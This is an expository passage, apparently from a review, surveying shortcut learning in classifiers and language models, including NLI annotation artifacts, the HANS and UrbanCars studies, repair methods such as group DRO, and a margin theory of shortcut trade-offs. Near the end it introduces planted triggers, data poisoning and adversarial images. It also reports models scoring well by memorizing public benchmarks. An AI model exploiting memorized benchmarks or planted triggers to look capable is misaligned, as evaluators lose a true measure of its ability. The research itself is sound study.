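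Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. To see how much the artifacts helped leading models, they retested three on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the full SNLI test to 72.7% on these examples. That is still more than twice the accuracy of guessing, so the model had learned something beyond the artifacts.

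Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contained "no", for example, would make the word a sign that the hypothesis was not a contradiction. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did better on another's than on SNLI, which suggests that their sentences share patterns.

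### Testing three suspected rules

A model that uses both sentences can still take a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models relied on three rules to predict entailment, and built a test called HANS from sentences where the rules fail.

| Suspected rule: predict entailment if... | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule fails | MultiNLI examples that support / contradict it |
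|---|---|---|
| All the hypothesis's words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

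The last column shows why a model might learn these rules. Even the 261 exceptions to the word-overlap rule are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could keep the rule and learn "negation means contradiction" as an exception.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When it wasn't, they scored below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. BERT did better than the others on two of the three rules but was still far below chance. It always answered entailment when the subject and object had swapped places, as in "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they were about equally accurate on both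 kinds of answer (75% and 77%), so they were probably not following the same rules.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. To check whether the models had simply memorized the sentence patterns, the researchers left some patterns out of the added examples. BERT handled some of the missing patterns well, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that implied the hypothesis. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the added examples, in which no passive sentence implied its hypothesis.

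In each of these studies, the researchers first had to suspect something specific, such as that the hypothesis was informative by itself or that the models ignored word order. An automatic search needs a general rule for what counts as suspicious.

### Should a single word ever predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires full understanding of language, no single word should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. Under this rule, even "amazing" is not a legitimate sign of a positive film review, because a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word would help a system that only had to sort reviews, but their rule is for testing whether a system understands how language expresses an opinion.

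This makes spuriousness something that a program can test. If a word appears n times and a share p̂ of its appearances have a certain label, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information, which is 1/3 in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI. To avoid many false alarms from so many tests, they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which requires a z of about 5. A word that appears 100 times then counts as an artifact if at least 57% of its appearances have the same label. For a word that appears 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

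They found far more artifacts than earlier work had, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which correlated with the neutral label, and "there" and "near", which correlated with entailment. These weak correlations also affected a trained model. When its input was a single word, the probability it gave to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly tied to that label than for those least tied to it. Single-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

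Collecting more data in the same way does not help. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who starts from unbiased examples but rejects a share r of those that pair a given word with one of two labels. The word then accompanies the other label with probability

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 20%, this is 55.6% instead of 50%. With 100 appearances, z is only 1.1, which is no evidence of bias. With 10,000, z is 11. The bias has not changed, but the larger dataset makes it detectable, and a model trained on that dataset can learn it too.

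Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this rule treats correlations alike even when they pose very different risks. If reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A different set of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Using a small artificial grammar, he shows that every word is uninformative about the label only if topics, opinions and negations are perfectly balanced. Almost every real dataset will therefore fail the test, and someone who knows the subject must decide which failures matter.

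Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words across labels is not enough to remove shortcuts. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each word appears once with each label. A model could still memorize the pairs and then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing every pair would remove this shortcut, but it would also leave nothing to learn from these two-word texts, since each would appear with both labels. Whether some intermediate level of balancing would be useful is an open question. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing all such correlations is desirable, because readers rely on default assumptions when a text does not state otherwise, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

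### How many cues there are to check

If word combinations count as cues, a search has to cover a huge number of them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs, and the number of three-word combinations is

10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹

If none of these combinations were related to the label and all were common enough to test, about 1.7 billion would still pass a test at the 1% level by chance. The correction that Gardner and colleagues used would exclude nearly all of these, but also some real cues. A single word that always appears with the same one of three labels passes their corrected test after 13 appearances, but a three-word combination would need 28, and most never appear that often. The count of combinations also leaves out sentence length, word order and comparisons between the two sentences, including the overlap that HANS was built to expose.

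### UNMASK, stage by stage

Ravuru and Srivastava avoid checking every combination by using a language model to suggest cues. Their pipeline, UNMASK, starts with 5,000 examples from MultiNLI. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives them in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that should not matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One test returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 listed negations. A program can therefore check a pattern on the whole dataset without relying on a language model's judgement for each pair.

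This produced 625 candidate tests, and removing duplicates left 395. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then compared each test's results with its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty tests. Discarding tests that still failed left 301, and merging those that described similar patterns in largely the same examples left 172.

The pipeline next runs a statistical test of whether each pattern is linked to a label in one part of the data, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the check on a separate part. It drops patterns that occur in almost all examples of a label or that predict the label poorly. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns that ranked highest on a mix of strength, frequency and precision.

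The test for whether a classifier depends on a pattern uses GPT-4o to edit sentences so that the pattern is removed but the correct label stays the same. The pattern's code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without access to the original label. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by a statistically significant average of more than 3 percentage points. Six of the ten are shown below.

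| Pattern | Associated label | Average fall for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| More than half of the words in common | Entailment | 13.2 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
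| "All", "never" or similar in both sentences, with a negative in only one | Contradiction | 10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 7.4 | Neither |

The test confirmed the same nine patterns in all three training runs of BERT and the same six in all three of RoBERTa. The rejection of the last pattern is uncertain because only 27 edited pairs were available to test it. Its average effect on BERT was about as large as that of negation, but Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test with so few pairs would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the time.

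The edits are also imperfect. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 edited inference pairs had kept their label. In one example, GPT-4o changed "neither" and "no one" to "cannot" and "unknown", and the code counted the negation as removed because "cannot" was not on its list. That edit tests reliance on the listed words more than on negation itself. When a sentence contained several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, so the measured effect may overstate one pattern's contribution.

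The last stage reduces the classifier's reliance on the confirmed patterns. In the version that worked best on HANS, a small model receives only these patterns, and training combines its predictions with the classifier's. The classifier gains little by repeating what the patterns already predict, so it has to learn from other evidence. Training also gives extra weight to unusual combinations of pattern and label. BERT's score on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Both models' accuracy on MultiNLI fell only slightly.

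Half of the HANS examples are entailments, so a classifier that always answered "entailment" would score 50%. On the other half, BERT improved a lot but still did badly:

| HANS examples where the rule fails | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 9.5% | 55.5% |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | 1.4% | 19.3% |
| Complete grammatical unit | 5.3% | 34.7% |

The first figure after retraining also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

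Much of the improvement did not require the new search. With a simpler version of the retraining, BERT scored 63.8% on HANS using UNMASK's patterns and 60.5% using the ten single words most strongly tied to the labels. The 60.5% score comes from one run, and the gap between the two scores is smaller than the variation between runs using UNMASK's patterns.

### Strong correlations that a classifier ignored

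Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the pipeline to two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where the task is to tell praise from criticism. In each set, the pipeline selected ten patterns that strongly predicted the label, such as the presence of "superb" or "terrible". There were enough examples to test five of the patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and BERT depended on none of those tested. Removing a pattern changed the probability of the label by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

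All of these words are artifacts by Gardner and colleagues' rule, but Ravuru and Srivastava consider zero the right answer, because reviewers use words like "superb" to express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. But the edits had to preserve that opinion, so the remaining text still had to express it, perhaps with another word of praise. The result shows that BERT did not depend on the listed words in particular, but it does not rule out that BERT counts positive and negative words without understanding how they fit together. The test also covered only one training run of one model.

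### What the search cannot express

UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a short piece of code. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, style and other matters of meaning among the shortcuts it will miss. It probably can't find the grammatical-unit rule from HANS either, because the code can use only basic text operations and cannot parse a sentence. A test for whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise would be easy to write, but it is not among the ten patterns. BERT's accuracy after retraining was lowest on examples of this kind.

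A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages to data in which people had ranked chatbot answers, none of the 95 candidates for one group of tasks survived. They could not tell whether the data had no surface cues or had cues their code could not describe.

The list also depends on which model proposes the patterns. When an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced GPT-4o, nine of the original ten patterns appeared among its candidates, but its final ten left out two that combined conditions on both sentences. BERT used nine out of ten proposed cues, but the share of its shortcuts that the list covers is unknown.

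One experiment gives a rough idea of what such a search can miss. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which people also marked mentions of eight identity groups. UNMASK was not given these marks, and it found patterns that mentioned six of the groups but missed "male" and "female". Retraining BERT with these patterns still raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers had achieved with human labels.

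### Do larger language models still take shortcuts?

BERT and RoBERTa are small by today's standards, and they learned these tasks from large labelled datasets. People usually give current language models instructions instead, sometimes with a few worked examples in the prompt. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that models pick up shortcuts from those examples. If the examples that mention cities are negative and those that mention countries are positive, a model may label a new sentence about a city as negative. If "A" is the right answer in more of the examples than "B", the model becomes more likely to choose "A".

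Studies in the review found that larger models were at least as prone to shortcuts as smaller ones, and several found that they were more prone. One explanation is that larger models are better at learning new rules from examples, including wrong ones. More extensive training also helps on some tests but not others. RoBERTa, which was trained more extensively than BERT, did far better on HANS before any repair, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was three points lower.

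*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate sentence structures with subject areas and do worse when a familiar structure appears with a different subject. The paper calls this explanation speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because their training data are not public. It did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes shortcuts in questions that require several steps. To name the capital of the country that hosted the 2020 Olympics, a model should first identify Japan, but it could go straight from "Olympics" to "Tokyo" because the words often appear together. Researchers can sometimes tell which route the model took by checking whether it internally represents the intermediate answer. In one arithmetic study covered by the survey, accuracy fell sharply when the premises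 appeared in a different order.

Models can also score well by memorizing benchmark problems. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which models did better on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent private problems. The gap was larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the public problems.

### Benchmarks that models can answer without the images

For models that accept both text and images, a modern counterpart to the hypothesis-only test is to remove the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images. In one family of models, these "blind" scores rose with the size of the language model, and the increase was larger than the gain from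 adding the images. This is consistent with larger models knowing more and being able to answer from memory.

Other benchmarks contain patterns that a model can learn. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions. To measure the effect of such patterns, Brown and colleagues split a benchmark into five parts, trained a text-only model on four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench but barely changed its score on MMMU, so models that answer MMMU questions correctly without seeing the images probably rely on general knowledge.

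A model can learn these patterns without access to the test questions. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without them. Most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding therefore didn't require the videos. They then removed 54% of the benchmark's questions, targeting the most predictable ones. The trained model's score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with them fell from 57.1 to 48.7.

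Some newer benchmarks are much harder to answer from the text alone. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual reasoning tasks three times each with the images and videos removed. It passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts and 67 at least once, mostly through lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. The wording of these tasks isn't enough to solve them. But this test cannot detect whether a model uses only part of an image or video.

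*ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for that shortcut in questions meant to require several images. It checked 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks, using two language models and human reviewers. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%.

Models also relied on single images for questions that required more than one. Cho and colleagues tested three open models on such questions, first with every image visible and then with all but one greyed out. Between 75% and 85% of the models' wrong answers with every image visible matched an answer they had given from a single image. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched about half the time. The models were fairly small, but one was from a recent series (Qwen3.5-9B) and another was a reasoning model.

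Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to discourage this shortcut, because a correct answer earns the same reward however the model reached it. Cho and colleagues changed how training distributes the reward over the words of an answer. Their method compares each word's probability given all the images with its probability given only the most helpful image, and gives more credit to words that depend on several images. This raised three models' scores on the multi-image questions by 2.6 to 6.0 points, more than twice the gain from any of the five standard methods they tried.

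## UrbanCars and what happens when only some shortcuts are removed

Developers can remove only the shortcuts they know about, and removing those can make a model rely more on the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, compare this to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built the UrbanCars dataset to measure the effect.

### Two cues in one picture

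Each UrbanCars image shows a car in the centre, a background scene, and an object to the right of the car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with rural backgrounds and rural objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

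The two cues vary independently, so both match the car in 90.25% of the images. The background alone does not match in 4.75%, the object alone in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is 20 of the 8,000 images.

A ResNet-50 trained by ERM scored 97.6% on new images with the same proportions as the training set. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background conflicted with the label, 11.2 points lower when only the object did, and 69.2 points lower when both did. The last drop is far larger than the other two combined, which suggests that one matching cue often made up for a conflicting one.

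Li and colleagues also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet, which researchers had been using for about a decade. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese-character watermark naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one, and ResNet-50 recognized only 48% of them, compared with 76% of photographs overall. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation photograph, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Every other model they tested also used the watermark to some extent. CLIP's accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points, probably because its training images from the web include watermarked cartons too.

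### Repairs and the labels they need

Group reweighting, in the version called group DRO, trains a model to reduce the error of whichever group currently has the highest error:

minimize over θ the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, such as "waterbird on land". It also fails if the network can memorize the training set, because then no group has any training error left to reduce. Under standard settings on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with both ERM and group DRO. With a penalty on large weights strong enough to prevent memorization, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

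Last-layer retraining, which Tsoy and Konstantinov also used, refits only a network's final layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common, so only that set needs group labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, explain why this can work. Their ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on the worst group in Waterbirds, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the backgrounds.

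Li and colleagues applied both repairs to UrbanCars, using labels for the background, the co-occurring object, or both. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when a cue was misleading.

| Repair | Labels used | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
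| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Whenever a repair used labels for only one cue, the model became less sensitive to that cue and more sensitive to the other. However, every such repair reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading.

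*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that labelling every cue becomes impractical as the number of shortcuts grows, because the groups get smaller. If four independent shortcuts each match the label 95% of the time, all four would mislead in only one image out of 160,000. Small groups also make it hard to choose between repaired models. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that this choice became unreliable when the validation set contained few images from the rare groups.

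Some methods try to infer the labels. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, treats the images it misclassifies as those with misleading cues, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. On UrbanCars, the result depended on the length of the first round. After one pass through the data, ERM's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. The method then reduced the accuracy drop from a misleading background to 8.1 points but raised the drop from a misleading object to 13.3. After two passes, the network relied on both cues about equally, and the method instead raised the background drop to 23.3 points and reduced the object drop to 5.3.

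Developers can also edit the training images so that a cue no longer predicts the label. This requires knowing which cue to change, but not labelling it in each image. On ImageNet, replacing textures as Geirhos and colleagues had done again made a network less dependent on them, but a watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 percentage points, up from 30. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than the UrbanCars results because ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the increase amounts to three images.

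Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate final layer for each type of edit and combines the layers according to which edit a new image most resembles. It reduced the three losses on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. They still had to specify the types of shortcut in advance, and they left unknown types to future work.

### Salience and the margin rule

Alavi explains the trade-off with a linear model that adds up the evidence from one intended feature and several shortcuts. The salience of a cue is the strength of its influence on the model's decision. In noisy data, where no cue is always right, it is

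s = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is how often the cue matches the label in training. A cue that matches 95% of the time has a salience of 2.94, and one that matches 80% of the time has a salience of 1.39. If every cue always matches the label in training, the maximum-margin argument applies instead, and a cue's salience is the square of its size.

A repair "covers" a shortcut if it replaces the cue at random in every training image, so that the cue no longer predicts the label and the model gives it no weight. The margin for a group of examples is then

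margin = (intended feature) + (uncovered shortcuts that match the label) − (uncovered shortcuts that mislead)

where each term is a salience or a sum of saliences. The model is right if the margin is above zero.

Suppose the intended feature has a salience of 1, shortcut A has 1.5 and shortcut B has 1. When only A misleads, the margin is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the model answers correctly. If a developer neutralizes B, which had been offsetting A, the margin falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the model answers incorrectly. The same change raises the margin in the worst group, where both shortcuts mislead, from −1.5 to −0.5.

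| Misleading cues | No repair | B neutralized | A neutralized | Both neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| A only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B only | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In this model, covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can cause errors in other groups, which may be much more common. In the UrbanCars training set, images where only the background is misleading are 19 times as common as images where both cues are.

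Partial coverage is enough when the intended feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts. In the example, neutralizing A leaves the intended feature and B tied at 1, which Alavi counts as an error. If B's salience were 0.9, neutralizing A would be enough. Covering the most salient shortcuts first reaches this point with the fewest repairs. But to know whether they have reached it, developers must know the combined salience of the remaining shortcuts, including any that nobody has found.

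### One bad edit

Developers often use generative models to edit the training images and another program, called a validator, to check that the labels are still correct. If an edit turns a sedan into a truck and the validator accepts it, the training set contains a truck labelled as an urban car.

In noiseless data, one such mistake can be enough to ruin the model. Suppose that the intended feature and one uncovered shortcut both have size 1 and always match the label. On a bad edit, the intended feature points the wrong way while the shortcut still matches the label. With weights w_c for the intended feature and w_s for the shortcut, the maximum-margin conditions are

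w_c + w_s ≥ 1 (ordinary examples)

−w_c + w_s ≥ 1 (the bad edit)

With the bad edit, the shortest solution gives the intended feature a weight of 0 (w_c) and the shortcut a weight of 1 (w_s), so the model is wrong whenever the shortcut misleads. Without the edit, both weights would be 0.5. In Alavi's simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights helps, as does even one genuine training example in which the uncovered shortcut misleads.

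Noisy data are more forgiving. If the intended feature matches the label with probability p and a single uncovered shortcut does so with probability q, the model tolerates a share of bad edits up to

(p − q) / (2p − 1)

With p = 95% and q = 90%, the limit is 5.6%. If no shortcuts remain uncovered, q falls to 50% and the limit rises to 50%. The validator therefore has to be most accurate when many shortcuts are still uncovered.

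### What the certificate covers

Alavi also derives a certificate, an upper limit on a model's error that holds with a chosen probability and applies to any kind of model. Apart from allowances for sampling error, the limit is

(error on ordinary data) + (share of accepted edits that change the model's answer) / (1 − b)

where b is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that are bad. With several types of edit, the certificate uses the type that gives the largest second term. An audit of a random sample of edits supplies b. If an audit of 50 edits finds no bad ones, b is still 5.8% at 95% confidence.

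The certificate covers ordinary data, data produced by any one of the tested types of edit, and mixtures of these. It does not cover images with several edits at once or shortcuts that none of the edits change. It also does not limit the error on images whose cues all point to the wrong label, because replacing a cue at random leaves it matching the label about half the time. Finally, it assumes that the validator is equally likely to accept a good edit on any image. If the validator tends to reject the good edits that would change the model's answer, the certificate can be too optimistic.

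### Tests on deep networks

In a linear model, the effects of cues add up, which need not be true of a deep network. Alavi tested the theory on photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of lines. Each matched the label in 95% of the training images. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on an i.i.d. test and 0% on the worst group. With all four shortcuts covered, its worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

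When Alavi covered a shortcut that matched the label but left a misleading one visible, accuracy on those images fell by an average of 32.7 points. Across all combinations of covered shortcuts, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes were in the direction the theory predicted.

Two predictions were less accurate. Groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already were predicted not to change, but they lost 8.5 points because the network often misjudged the animal itself and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting those errors. Bad edits also did damage gradually instead of causing the predicted collapse at a threshold.

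The linear model also takes the features as given, whereas a deep network has to learn them. In this experiment, retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%. The network was trained from scratch on data full of shortcuts and never properly learned to represent the animals. Kirichenko and colleagues' network for Waterbirds had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped it represent the birds.

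In another test, Alavi added four more shortcuts and covered only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups in which only the new shortcuts were misleading, so robustness to the covered shortcuts did not extend to the others. The extra shortcuts also made each other harder to detect. Randomizing one cue at a time and checking for changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, because the other shortcuts outweighed the altered one. Measuring changes in the margin instead revealed all eight. A developer who checks only for changed answers could therefore wrongly conclude that a model has no shortcuts.

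The theory also held fairly well on bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% for the unrepaired network to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered. But covering the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading.

When only the background was covered, making 5% of the edits bad reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, which is worse than with no repair. Alavi had predicted that the network would tolerate up to 10% bad edits. After seeing that prediction fail, Alavi derived a correction for the small share of waterbirds in the data, which lowered the predicted limit to 3%.

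### Exact edits and generated edits

The edits in these experiments were exact because Alavi had assembled the images from separate parts and could replace one without changing the rest. Developers who start with ordinary photographs usually can't do this. They also need to know what to edit, so Alavi built a system that uses the model's mistakes to find cues it may be relying on. The system captions images that the model misclassifies or is unsure about, compares them with images that the model classifies confidently and correctly, and asks a language model what differs in the setting. It then edits the suspected cue and measures how much the model's margin changes.

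In one version, a language model matched each suspected shortcut to an exact edit from a list made for the benchmarks, such as swapping the background. In the other, an image generator made the edits. The table gives the worst-group accuracies. Spawrious is a benchmark in which the location shown in an image is a misleading cue.

| Dataset | ERM | Exact edits | Generated edits | Last-layer retraining with group labels |
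|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one main location per class | 55.1% | Not available | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, two locations per class | 34.1% | Not available | 46.5% | 44.1% |

With exact edits, the system did better than last-layer retraining on all three datasets where such edits were possible. But the list contained only edits that suited these benchmarks, so this version tested only whether the system could choose the right repair from it, not whether it could invent one.

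Generated edits improved on ERM in five of the six cases but did much worse than exact edits. They rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other. On CelebA, the system identified the shortcut, gender, but could not repair it. In one run, the audit rejected the edit that changed gender directly, and in the other two, no edits remained. Alavi concludes that the image editor was a bigger obstacle than finding the shortcuts.

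The UrbanCars validation set also made the shortcuts easier to find. Misleading cues are as common in it as matching ones, so the system had many revealing mistakes to study, but someone had to know the cues to balance the set. The result on the birds with watermarks is more encouraging, because the system found both shortcuts from only about six mistakes per class.

### Repairs for shortcuts that nobody has identified

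Several other methods aim to repair a model without anyone naming its shortcuts. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for them in a network's internal representation of each image. If a network classifies both a waterbird and a landbird as waterbirds, the two images probably share something that the network wrongly treats as evidence, such as water. The method finds such shared features, which need not be anything a person could name, and retrains the last layer so that they no longer predict the label.

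In Alavi's comparison, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy to 88.5% on UrbanCars and 82.4% on CelebA, but it did not improve on ERM in either version of Spawrious. A likely reason is that ShortcutProbe learns from the network's mistakes on held-out images. In Spawrious, those images resembled the training data, and the network misclassified fewer than ten per class. If the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data, the network may make too few mistakes to reveal the shortcut.

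*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains models without searching for shortcuts. It trains one transformer with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, then trains a second to imitate the first while randomly hiding parts of the input from its attention. This should stop the second model from depending on any one region. On photographs with added watermarks, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% with misleading backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with misleading watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. None of the four methods that infer shortcut labels gained more than 0.6 points on any of these tests.

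The gains are modest, since accuracy on ordinary images was about 98%, but none of the three tests showed a trade-off between the two cues. A language task did show a trade-off. On question pairs chosen so that a word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% for pairs with different meanings but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% for pairs with the same meaning.

Other methods group images by how the network represents them. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and Ren, 2025) reports worst-group gains of more than 20 points over ERM. *SAGE* (2026) generates extra images for under-represented clusters and reaches 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Researchers usually use these two datasets to test for a single known shortcut, so the scores don't measure whether a repair made the model rely more on another one.

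UrbanCars remains difficult for newer models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares models trained on both images and text. The correlation between a model's size and its accuracy was 0.52 when both cues matched the car and only 0.16 when both misled. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested repairs for CLIP on the same dataset. Every method that relied on a language model to supply the cue did worse than the unrepaired classifier. The paper's own method raised accuracy on the worst combination of cues from 38.7% to 81.2%. On a separate dataset of face images, the method worked better when the training data contained more examples that contradicted the shortcut.

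## Hidden image patterns and planted triggers as shortcuts an attacker can use

In the earlier cases, shortcuts failed when conditions happened to change, as when a network received X-rays from a new hospital. An attacker can change the conditions on purpose, either by altering the inputs to a trained model (evasion) or by altering the data it learns from (poisoning). In both cases, the attacker can use cues that people don't notice.

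### Images altered to fool a network

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still recognize it. An article in Communications of the ACM describes how researchers at Google added imperceptible patterns to a picture of a school bus until a network confidently labelled it an ostrich. In 2018, students at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle that Google's image recognition service consistently classified as a rifle from different angles. Alterations made to fool one network often fool others, including those with a different design.

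Many researchers treated adversarial examples as quirks of the networks, caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them come from real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. If the label y is −1 or +1, a feature is useful when

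E[y · f(x)] > 0

so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging allowed change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

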